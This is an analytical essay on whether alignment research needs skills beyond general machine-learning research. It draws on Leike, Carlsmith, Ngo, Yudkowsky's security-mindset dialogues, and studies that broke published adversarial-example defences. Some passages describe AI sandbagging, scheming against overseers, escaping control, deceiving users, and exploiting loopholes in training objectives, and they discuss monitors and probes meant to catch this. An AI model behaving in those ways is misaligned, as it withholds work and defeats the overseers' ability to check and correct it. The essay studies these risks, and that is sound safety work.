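# Is alignment research skill distinct from general AI research skill?

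## What is an automated alignment researcher, and what is in dispute?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research, its usual counterpart, is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Several AI laboratories hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems, because human researchers are few and slow and the work may have to be done quickly. People in the field disagree about what skills such a system would need and what else it could do.

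Both definitions classify research by its purpose, although some researchers, including Richard Ngo, would rather classify it by its character. A definition based on purpose doesn't settle whether the two kinds of research feel different to the person doing them.

In December 2023, a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published alignment research in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The weaker model stands in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future system whose work they cannot fully check. By contrast, a researcher who changes a training procedure so that a model reaches the same test score with half the computation is doing capabilities research, since the computation saved can go into a larger model.

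In both projects, someone chooses a question, designs an experiment that could answer it, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and decides what follows. In the efficiency project, the question is more or less given (can we make this more efficient?) and the result is a number. The supervision project is similar in the middle steps, where people write and run training code, but differs more at the start and end. Someone had to see that two existing models could stand in for people and a machine that does not exist yet, and someone has to judge afterwards how far the analogy holds.

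Jan Leike, then joint head of the OpenAI team, drew a similar line when Daniel Filan (2023) asked him, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, what an automated alignment researcher would do. Leike sorted the tasks into two "buckets". The first is work that a person would also do to make AI more capable, namely implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is everything else alignment requires, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight (the use of AI to help people judge work that is hard to judge) or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected the wider field to automate the ordinary machine learning work anyway, and saw automating the rest as his own team's job. The border is blurrier than the two buckets suggest, because Leike agreed with Filan that the alignment bucket runs from research directions all the way down to which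 script to run right now.

### Where the milestone came from

Leike proposed the idea before the team existed. In March 2022, on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, he described a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. People would only need to build one AI system aligned well enough to speed up research into aligning more capable systems, rather than solve alignment once and for all. Leike thought this system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel, and people could pick out the good ideas, which he considered easier than having them. He also warned that a system of nearly the same design might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because most of the time spent on empirical alignment research, which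 tests ideas with experiments on models, resembles time spent on ordinary machine learning.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company planned to then run that system on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

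The team lasted ten months. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised computing power, and one said that the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not answer his request for comment. The episode is poor evidence on whether anyone can build an automated alignment researcher, because the team had too little time and computing power to find out.

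*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the most exact definition. Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product) for AI labour that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. These tasks include conceptual alignment research, which people must judge by argument because neither experiment nor formal proof can yet settle it. The definition allows for human supervision, and Carlsmith thinks that even a system well above human level might still work under it. He uses "hand-off" for the separate stage at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

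These definitions differ in how much they require, which matters for whether an automated alignment researcher needs special skills. A system that only writes code could meet Leike's 2022 description by accelerating alignment research, but it would not meet Carlsmith's, which also requires the system to choose the research questions.

Leike took a position in between in his interview, where he wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The last few per cent make a large difference to output. If AI does a share *p* of a researcher's work in negligible time and the person does the rest at the old speed, output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is ten at 90%, a hundred at 99% and a thousand at 99.9%. A skill that AI lacks can therefore limit the gain even if it takes up little of the working day. If choosing the next question takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI can't do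 it, output grows at most tenfold, however fast AI writes code.

*Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports a count of Anthropic's AI research and development activities, which the company had its own Claude agents carry out. According to the count, Claude models led 26% of the activities in August 2026, doing most of the work under human supervision, and none of the activities was fully autonomous. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capabilities progress. Anthropic based this judgement on the models it expects, not on what it has observed from current ones.

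### Two claims that can come apart

Two claims are in dispute. The separate-skill claim is that alignment research needs skills that machine learning research does not. The dual-use claim is that anyone who can do alignment research can also do capabilities research, where "dual-use" describes knowledge or ability that is useful for both kinds of research.

The separate-skill claim and the dual-use claim can both be true. Even if alignment research takes a special talent, an AI with that talent could still speed up capabilities research, because it may also have the skills that capabilities research needs. Let *A* be the set of skills that alignment research needs and *C* the set that capabilities research needs. The separate-skill claim is true if *A* has at least one member outside *C*. The dual-use claim is true if every member of *C* is also in *A*. Suppose that both fields need the ability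 to run experiments, and that adversarial thinking (asking how a system could be made to fail) and large-scale engineering (keeping an enormous training run going) may each be needed by both fields or by only one.

| Alignment needs (*A*) | Capabilities needs (*C*) | Separate-skill claim | Dual-use claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| experiments, adversarial thinking | experiments | true | true |
| experiments | experiments | false | true |
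| experiments, adversarial thinking | experiments, large-scale engineering | true | false |
| experiments | experiments, large-scale engineering | false | false |

The skills in the table are placeholders, and whether adversarial thinking is peculiar to alignment is an open question. But the table shows that either claim can be true without the other, and that both can be true at once. The case where both are true is uncomfortable because a laboratory could then have an excellent automated capabilities researcher that is no use for alignment, while any automated alignment researcher it managed to build would also be a capabilities researcher.

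The sets simplify the question in two ways. First, skills come in degrees, so alignment might use only skills that machine learning also uses, but need more of them. Second, real AI systems do not have exactly the skills that one job requires. If the training that produces good adversarial thinking also produces good large-scale engineering, then every actual alignment researcher will be able to do capabilities research, even though alignment research does not require that ability. This version of the dual-use claim is about which abilities occur together in the models people build, so only measurements of those models can settle it.

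In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI came close to denying that alignment research requires separate skills. It called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited successful machine learning researchers with no background in alignment to apply. Three weeks later, Leike was more guarded. He said that alignment research is very similar to machine learning research, but that there was still "a lot" of work specific to alignment, because the problem is so vague and experts disagree about the most promising directions. The two statements are compatible if newcomers can learn the alignment-specific part on the job, which an AI system might or might not be able to do.

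In the interview, Leike himself raised the dual-use worry that a model good enough to take over much of alignment research could presumably also run experiments on computing efficiency, and so help build a more capable successor. He answered that large training runs take months, and people could use the system in the meantime. He added that nobody knows how many easy efficiency gains are left. He also argued that far more people already work on capabilities than on alignment, so if both groups got the same benefit, alignment would gain proportionally more.

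These replies are about how much damage the ability would do, not whether the system would have it, and the last one depends on what "equally" means. If there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and AI adds the equivalent of 1,000 people to each side, alignment goes from a tenth of the capabilities effort to more than half of it. If AI instead makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays at one to ten. OpenAI no longer describes a specialist. Its current target is a single AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

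### Having a skill, showing it, having it checked, using it well

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways in which automated alignment research can fail. If a laboratory asks an AI system for a plan to find out whether another model is deceiving its overseers, and the reviewers think the plan is worthless, the system may be bad at alignment research, but on his account that is only one possible explanation.

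The system may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not show it because nobody has found the prompt or training that brings it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and Carlsmith suspects this will be harder in alignment than elsewhere because the field is young, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Perhaps the plan was good and the reviewers could not tell. Finally, the system may be able to produce a good plan but unwilling to. Deliberately holding back is called "sandbagging", which Carlsmith discusses as part of "scheming", where an AI works against its overseers in pursuit of power.

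Each problem has a different remedy. A missing skill calls for a more capable model or different training. Poor elicitation calls for better examples and feedback. If the reviewers are at fault, a more capable model may make matters worse, because its plans will be even harder to judge. If the system is unwilling, even good reviewers are not enough, because rejecting bad research does not reveal the good research that the system withheld.

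In practice the four overlap, as an example from Leike's interview shows. He hoped to avoid giving an AI long-term goals by splitting research into small tasks, such as looking at some results and suggesting what to do next. Filan objected that nobody can do that task well without the whole problem in view. Leike answered that the prompt could include the broader goals, and that people could train the system by judging whether a suggested direction looked better than any they would have thought of. This may well work, but it makes the system's skill at choosing directions depend on the trainers' skill at recognising good ones, so training would pass any weakness in their checking on to the system.

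Carlsmith doubts that lack of skill will be the lasting obstacle. He expects any AI able to escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, and thinks an AI that escaped would probably have to solve the alignment problem eventually for its own purposes. He therefore focuses mostly on cases where an AI has the skill but people fail to access it safely. However, his argument is about systems powerful enough to be dangerous, and it gives no reason to expect the skill earlier, in the weaker systems that a laboratory would prefer to start with.

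The separate-skill claim concerns only the first of the four, ability. Bad alignment research from an AI supports the claim only after someone has ruled out poor elicitation, poor checking and unwillingness. Good alignment research does not refute it, because the AI may have the extra skill. The dual-use claim is also about ability, so it can be true even if the AI refuses to do capabilities research or its owners choose never to ask for it.

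## Do alignment and capabilities research differ in aims or in skills?

If alignment and capabilities research differ only in their aims, alignment research skill is not distinct from general AI research skill. To automate alignment research, a laboratory with an automated capabilities researcher would then only need to assign it alignment work and make sure it was willing to do it.

A commenter on *Defining alignment research* (2024), a blog post in which AI researcher Richard Ngo calls the usual concept confused, preferred to classify research by the researcher's main goal. On this view, people who mainly want to find out how to make AI systems aligned do alignment research, and those who mainly want to find out how to make them more capable do capabilities research. The commenter hoped that many people would stop asking how to design a training run that produces AGI (artificial general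 intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and start asking whether AGI would be aligned if their colleagues built it with something like today's methods. The commenter cared much less whether alignment researchers moved from scalable oversight to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

Even if alignment research initially differs from capabilities research only in its aim, studying whether a future system would be aligned may require skills that building the system does not.

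The goals can also be hard to separate. *Alignment and capabilities*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people intend their systems to be capable. If alignment means doing what the user intends, a chess program that wins more games is both more capable and more aligned. One reader replied on LessWrong, another forum, that the distinction is clear because "alignment" in its strict sense covers only methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people and their organisations. This definition would exclude better chess, but it is hard to apply because nobody can yet test a method on such a system.

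### Can motives identify alignment research?

Ngo objected to the goal-based definition with the example of Chris Olah, who is known for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone, yet under this definition someone could read all of Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether he is an alignment researcher. Ngo had talked to Olah and was confident that he cared about alignment, but could not tell whether curiosity about neural networks made up 10% or 90% of his motivation. Oddly, the definition would also count training a cutting-edge model as alignment research if the aim is to let others study its alignment, although the work consists of building a more capable model.

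The commenter replied that research done purely out of curiosity is basic science and belongs in neither category. The commenter also argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state their motives.

Ngo applied his point to hiring for an interpretability team. He would choose someone fascinated by neural networks who rarely thinks about alignment over someone who cares deeply about alignment but finds the networks dull, because he believes curiosity has driven the greatest breakthroughs. A reader disagreed and preferred the person who cares about alignment, giving Sam Marks as an example. In the reader's view, Marks achieves more than most interpretability researchers because he tries to make the techniques useful, though he builds on the work of people who did not start from a practical goal. Both positions are about how motivation affects the choice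 of problems and the quality of the work, and neither depends on a talent specific to alignment.

Ngo also worried that funders who used the definition would reward people for expressing the right beliefs. The commenter who had proposed it denied holding the view Ngo attributed to them, and answered that funders should judge a proposal by how useful it looks for alignment, whatever the applicant's motives. This makes the goal-based definition advice to researchers about what to work on, rather than a test that outsiders could apply to the work.

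People who agree to judge research by its usefulness can still reach opposite verdicts. Habryka, another participant, considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment, about as relevant as the work of top capabilities researchers. He first attributed this to motivation, but when someone asked whether he was inferring it from Olah's motives, he said no, and that he relied on his own detailed picture of the alignment problem. Nobody in the exchange questioned Olah's skill at studying neural networks. If Habryka is right, a person can be very good at studying neural networks and still contribute little to alignment. That could be because they have a different aim or because they judge poorly which problems matter, and only the second explanation would support the claim that alignment research requires a separate skill.

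TW123, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that people who argue over whether work counts as alignment or capabilities often want to know whether the researcher is a good person for doing it.

### Worst cases and cognition

Ngo's post raises three objections to sorting research by its usefulness. First, usefulness is hard to predict, because great research often connects fields in ways that become clear only along the way, as when physicists studying the stars arrived at laws for objects on Earth. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses, including making AI more capable. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky regards most existing alignment research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings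 of its answers. Third, most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters for AGI, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and probably won't generalise far. Ngo calls this applications research and thinks that some published counts of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading because of it. Leike's argument that capabilities researchers vastly outnumber alignment researchers is weaker if many of those he counts do applications research.

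A further problem, raised in a comment under *A note about differential technological development*, is that most of the ways a project might help alignment have not happened yet. People can therefore argue for almost any verdict, and they will want to conclude that their own work does good.

Ngo therefore looks for features visible in the research itself and proposes two, one of which is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. Suppose a model lies in one conversation out of 10,000, at random. Its honesty score is 99.99%, and a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no lies (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If the model lies only when it expects to get away with it, even a much larger test may contain none. People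 can search for failures deliberately, but they find only what they can think of, and Ngo says that formally verifying important safety properties would require research breakthroughs.

His other feature is a scientific approach, which tries to understand how models work rather than just make them work. A study of optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) would be science but would mostly lead to better optimisers, so he narrows this to research on cognition rather than behaviour. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner explained behaviour through rewards and punishments and held that nobody could study inner states scientifically. Ngo thinks that when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, it becomes hard to predict what it will do without knowing what goes on inside it.

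Combining the two features, Ngo arranges fields of AI research in a grid. The explanations in brackets are additions.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | scaling (larger models, more data) | RLHF | adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause errors) |
| Science of behaviour | optimisation science | scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried) |
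| Science of cognition | concept-based interpretability (looking for human concepts inside a model) | mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering its parts) | agent foundations |

Ngo defines capabilities research as whatever lies near the top left and alignment research as whatever lies near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. He admits that the exact placement of each field is subjective. OpenAI's scalable oversight experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, would fall in the middle.

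A reviewer of the post agrees with its general direction but would change both axes. The reviewer would replace "cognition or behaviour" with "gears-level or surface-level", where gears-level research explains the underlying mechanism, because a researcher can look inside an algorithm and still learn only that changing a certain parameter raises the score. The reviewer also suggests replacing "worst or average case" with "robust or fragile". Fragile methods are good enough when people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, but robust methods are necessary if even a single failure would be unacceptable.

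The reviewer adds two axes. The first is whether a problem involves people as well as AI. Alignment does, which makes it a "two-body" problem, and people are confused about their own preferences. The second is whether the research is precise or vague. Precision alone is not enough, since scaling laws (formulas for how performance grows with a model's size, data and computation) can be precise without explaining any mechanism.

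Most of these features describe aims or methods. Wanting to rule out the worst case is an aim, because it sets what counts as success, and robustness is a stricter version of the same standard. Studying cognition is a method that people can learn like other laboratory techniques. The two-body axis concerns subject matter, and precision is a standard of quality that capabilities researchers often meet. Each could still depend on an ability. For example, some people may be much better than others at imagining how a system could fail, and Ngo himself says that secure software takes different skills from ordinary software. But he is classifying research rather than the people who do it, and someone can adopt an aim or a method without being good at it.

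One argument in the review bears directly on skill. The reviewer writes that explaining mechanisms and building robust methods would help capabilities research too, but that capabilities researchers can often make progress without doing either, while alignment researchers probably can't solve their problem that way. If so, an ability can be useful for both kinds of research but necessary only for alignment, which is all the separate-skill claim requires.

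### Two projects, step by step

Suppose one researcher wants to raise a language model's score on a mathematics test by filtering its training data, and another wants to know whether a probe, a small classifier that takes a larger model's internal state as input, can detect when that model is lying. The simplest probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of numbers that make up the model's internal state at one layer. The second researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples and treats a result above zero as a lie. The first researcher can filter data with the same formula, using a list of numbers that describes a document as *h* and keeping the document if the result is above zero.

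| Step | Filtering data for mathematics | Probing for lies | Same skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Would better data raise the score? | Could internal states reveal a lie that the text hides? | may differ |
| Define success | a higher score on problems with known answers | decide what counts as a lie and when the model knows the truth | may differ |
| Collect and label data | documents, sorted into useful and useless | answers, sorted into honest and dishonest | partly |
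| Write the code | load, clean and process the data | load, clean and process the data | yes |
| Train a small classifier | on documents | on internal states | yes |
| Run the large model | train it on the filtered data | record its internal states as it answers | yes |
| Set up comparisons | the same amount of unfiltered data | a classifier that reads only the text | yes |
| Compute the results | test scores and margins of error | lies caught and false alarms | yes |
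| Try to break the result | new problems, a check for leaked answers | unfamiliar lies, a model with reasons to hide them | may differ |
| Decide what it means | use the filter on a larger model, or drop it | judge whether the probe would catch the lies that matter | may differ |

Five of the ten steps in the table take the same skills in alignment and capabilities research, and a sixth takes partly the same skills. These steps probably take up most of a researcher's working day, which would fit Leike's 2022 judgement that most time spent on empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning. However, neither the table nor his judgement is a measurement.

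*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both purposes, supports the view that the two kinds of research partly overlap. Its author tells capabilities researchers that some alignment work addresses fundamental machine learning problems, such as learning from a small number of human preferences or handling data unlike the training data, and that alignment researchers can work faster if they know how the newest models are built and run. The guide mentions data filtering and linear probes. However, its author chose topics that overlap, so the list can't show how much alignment research doesn't.

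Even some problems that seem specific to lie detection are ordinary statistical problems. Suppose the model lies in one answer out of 1,000, and the probe flags 95% of the lies but also 1% of the honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 95 lies and 999 honest answers, so fewer than one in eleven flagged answers will be a lie. Engineers who build fraud detectors face the same problem, and a good one would recognize it here.

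Defining a lie is harder. A false answer is not a lie if the model believes it, so the researcher needs cases where the model knows the truth and says something else. Telling the model to lie is an easy way to produce them, but a probe trained on such examples may only learn to recognise a model following an instruction to say false things, and it could miss a model that deceives people without being told to. More data of the same kind will not fix this. The researcher has to notice the problem, think of a test that would expose it, and judge how far a good result on staged lies applies to real ones.

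The comparison is somewhat unfair to capabilities research, because filtering data is a routine project with a ready-made question. Choosing an entirely new way to train models would take far more judgement. Conversely, an alignment researcher who only had to reduce a probe's false alarms on a fixed set of examples would start with a question and a score. So choosing a question well is not obviously specific to alignment. Defining success, trying to break the result and deciding what it means are better candidates for a separate skill. A new training method eventually produces a model that people can test on the tasks they built it for, and disappointing scores will reveal a bad choice. But a probe can do well on every staged lie and still fail on the first real one, and the researcher has to anticipate that failure without a score that reveals it.

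## Is worst-case, adversarial thinking a separate skill?

To find out whether a lie-detecting probe will miss the first real lie, a researcher has to think like someone who wants it to fail. Computer security professionals routinely think this way. They call it "security mindset", which means asking how someone could make a system fail and distrusting assumptions that nobody has defended. Under Ngo's worst-case criterion, preventing rare failures is an aim of alignment research. This may take an ability that strong machine learning researchers often lack, and that AI systems may lack too.

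### Why random tests miss rare failures

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations will usually miss the failure, but across 10 million conversations, users will run into it about 100 times.

| Random tests | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% |

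A system that passes every test may still fail many times in use. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow as many as 3,000 failures in 10 million uses.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. An adversary doesn't pick conversations at random, and can repeat one that triggers the failure as often as they like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme case in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. In his example, a program accepts one kilobyte of input, so it has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program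 may be able to construct one.

### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

The dialogue takes the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier and quotes him at length. Schneier once opened an ant farm with a friend and found a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that a company would send ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that it would send live ants to anyone he named. He writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security professionals think about how to make them fail. He suspects that this way of thinking is much harder to teach than cryptography or software security.

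Yudkowsky thinks Schneier's term "security mindset" covers two skills. The easier one, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is noticing which assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

His main example is a computer that checks passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the password file, so they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover every password, and an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Adding more hidden keys helps very little. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each of seven keys, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there is also a 10% chance of a flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk, including all seven keys, the real risk is at least 10%.

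The deeper solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still can't log in with what is in it. The designer would still protect the file in case the hash function has a weakness, but the system no longer depends on the file staying secret.

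Yudkowsky tentatively suggests practising this by writing down the facts that make a system safe. For a password system, these might be that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses, which together leave the attacker a chance of about 1 in 1,100. "Nobody can guess the password" would only restate the hope. The limit on guesses also needs to be justified. If the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts under a month and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections, the total stays below about 780 billion. Someone who doubts the system is safe can then say which of these numbers they doubt.

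Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very quickly while running unattended overnight, he answered that the design should not depend on that guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened, so that it is safe whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

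### Can people learn it?

In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's security professional claims that security mindset is a different talent from general intelligence and even from programming ability. The character argues that the internet would be far more secure if clever programmers usually had it.

One reader, who had recently taken a course in computer security, found this evidence weak. The reader guessed that ordinary paranoia and the deeper kind differ only in degree. Exam scores in the course had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. The reader also thought insecure software had a simpler explanation, that nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack that never happens. At one company where the reader worked, attackers got in because an engineer had used the standard print function instead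 of the safe version. A search of the code would have found the mistake, but nobody had run one.

Some people do learn the skill. A comment under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a medical equipment company that made a development manager its head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge the work of outside consultants and hire real specialists. Schneier, after remarking that security mindset is difficult to teach, praised a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it.

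The reader is probably right that bad incentives explain much of the insecure software, so the state of the internet is poor evidence that adversarial thinking is a rare talent. The exam scores are not much better as evidence against this, because students can do well by knowing about old flaws without being able to find new ones. Adversarial thinking could also be teachable and vary by degree and still be a separate skill, as long as someone can be excellent at machine learning without it.

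### Published defences that failed

The best evidence on that point comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model make a mistake. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows an image classifier that identifies a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then labels an almost identical photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence.

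Many researchers have published peer-reviewed papers reporting that their defences against images altered to fool classifiers worked when tested. Other researchers then tested the same defences more carefully. These later results are easy to verify, because a classifier either labels the altered images correctly or it doesn't. Since the researchers who proposed the defences were competent at machine learning, this comes close to a natural experiment on whether that competence includes the ability to find flaws in one's own work.

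In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. Of 13 defence papers, nine assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model and offered no mathematical proof of robustness. They reduced six of these nine defences to about 0% accuracy and partly broke a seventh. Those seven had passed the standard tests without making the classifier truly robust. They concluded that a defence has to withstand possible future attacks as well as existing ones.

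Researchers then began to test each defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. This was standard practice by 2020, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke 13 defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. The papers proposing those defences had included adaptive attacks, but these were too weak. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the 2020 paper concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

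Carlini and Wagner had earlier evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples, according to the survey of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Among the defences that have held up, the survey reports that adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images, makes it more robust. But it works poorly for large models, protects only against the kinds of attack used in training and lowers accuracy on normal images. Other defences come with proofs of robustness, but these typically cover only alterations even smaller than ones people fail to notice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past language models' defences.

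These totals probably exaggerate how often defences fail, because researchers who break defences choose which ones to examine. The ICLR sample is the fairest because it covers every defence of its type at one conference, and seven failures out of nine is still a very poor result.

The failures alone don't show that the authors lacked a skill, because robust image classification may be too hard for anyone to have built a good defence. Stronger evidence is that neither the authors nor the reviewers discovered that the defences didn't work. In his talk, Carlini took a recent defence from a top computer security conference, whose classifier normally labelled 92% of images correctly. When he ran the authors' own attack, which should have lowered accuracy, accuracy rose to 100% on a sample of images. The authors had explained this in their paper, but Carlini took it as a sign that something was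 wrong with the test. He changed one character, and accuracy fell to 5%. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, good security engineers react the same way. When a system behaves unexpectedly, even harmlessly, they conclude that they have misunderstood it.

Incentives could explain some of this, because a researcher who breaks their own defence has no defence to publish. If incentives were the whole explanation, laboratories could solve the problem by asking someone else to do the testing. But the researchers who built the 13 defences had tried to break them, and had done so after the 2018 results showed the field what could go wrong. This does not prove that finding such flaws takes a rare talent, but it is good evidence that people can be strong machine learning researchers and still be bad at finding flaws in their own defences.

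Carlini gave the talk to alignment researchers as a warning. In ten years, researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and made very limited progress on telling a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old can do. He thinks alignment researchers have a harder problem. A classifier's goal is easy to state, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini can find out within two days whether a defence of an image classifier works, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. When a listener suggested that text might be easier to defend because it offers an attacker fewer possible inputs, he agreed that it might, but said he would not be able to tell whether someone had succeeded. He advised them to choose alignment problems that can be solved without first solving adversarial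 examples.

He also explained that adversaries are useful even to people who are not worried about attackers, because they help estimate the worst case. If someone trying hard to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is very unlikely to do it by chance.

### Does alignment have an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, doubts that the habits of computer security suit the problem of giving AI good values, mainly because training has no adversary. Attackers will adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none, but the training process won't adapt to defeat a method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution. He also points out that parents don't raise children with a security mindset, and that people can be good without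 being incorruptible, since extreme pain or hunger could make anyone act badly. He cares about whether a person or an AI tries to avoid the situations that would corrupt them.

Pope claims that the laws governing training do not "think back". He accepts that some alignment work involves adversaries, such as users who try to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules, and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary.

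One commenter replied that the intelligence worth worrying about is the AI itself, and that asking "how does this break?" and "what happens if the AI thinks about this?" is a very basic alignment skill. After Pope's answer, the commenter agreed that training is neutral but still saw a need for security mindset. Training searches for a program that scores well on the developers' chosen objective and data. The commenter thinks most choices of objective and data would produce a misaligned AI, so developers have to look for flaws in their choice before training. In Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue, the security professional made a similar point, saying that the "optimization part" matters more than the adversary. Any process that searches hard for a particular result can reach strange states its designer never imagined, whether or not it has intentions.

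Pope agrees that AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes in their objectives, but thinks the field has made enormous progress on this, mostly because large models are now better at inferring from limited feedback what people want. The two sides therefore agree that security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists, but disagree about how easily training produces one. Researchers who work on AI control, which assumes that a model may be hostile, would need the skill whichever side is right.

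Pope suggests raising his 99% to nearly 100% by training several models and having them check one another, among other methods. A security engineer would also question the assumption that the models would fail for unrelated reasons. If three models each have a 1% chance of being misaligned, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are misaligned is one in a million. If the same mistake in the training data would misalign all three, the chance stays near 1 in 100. As with the seven keys, the developers would have to work out what the models have in common before they could rely on the checks.

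Capabilities researchers also have to deal with models that exploit loopholes, because gaming a score does not make a model more useful. But they can often wait for the problem to show up in practice before fixing it.

### Do AI systems lack the skill?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can break published defences, as Athalye and Tramèr did. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence of an image classifier and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research projects and 24 from a Google self-study course, where published defences were rewritten to make them easy to analyse. A program can score the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the images.

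A later version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, has newer scores:

| System | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models are almost equal on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real defences. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't show up in the exercises.

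The agents' weaker results on the real defences do not necessarily mean that they lack adversarial thinking. The exercises are simplified versions of real published defences, so much of the difference between the two lies in the code. Research code is often messy and badly documented, and the agents may have had the right idea about a defence's weakness without turning it into a working attack. The models may also have seen the exercises in training, since they come from a public course. They may likewise have seen attacks on some of the real defences, which other researchers had already published, but Carlini and colleagues found that giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much.

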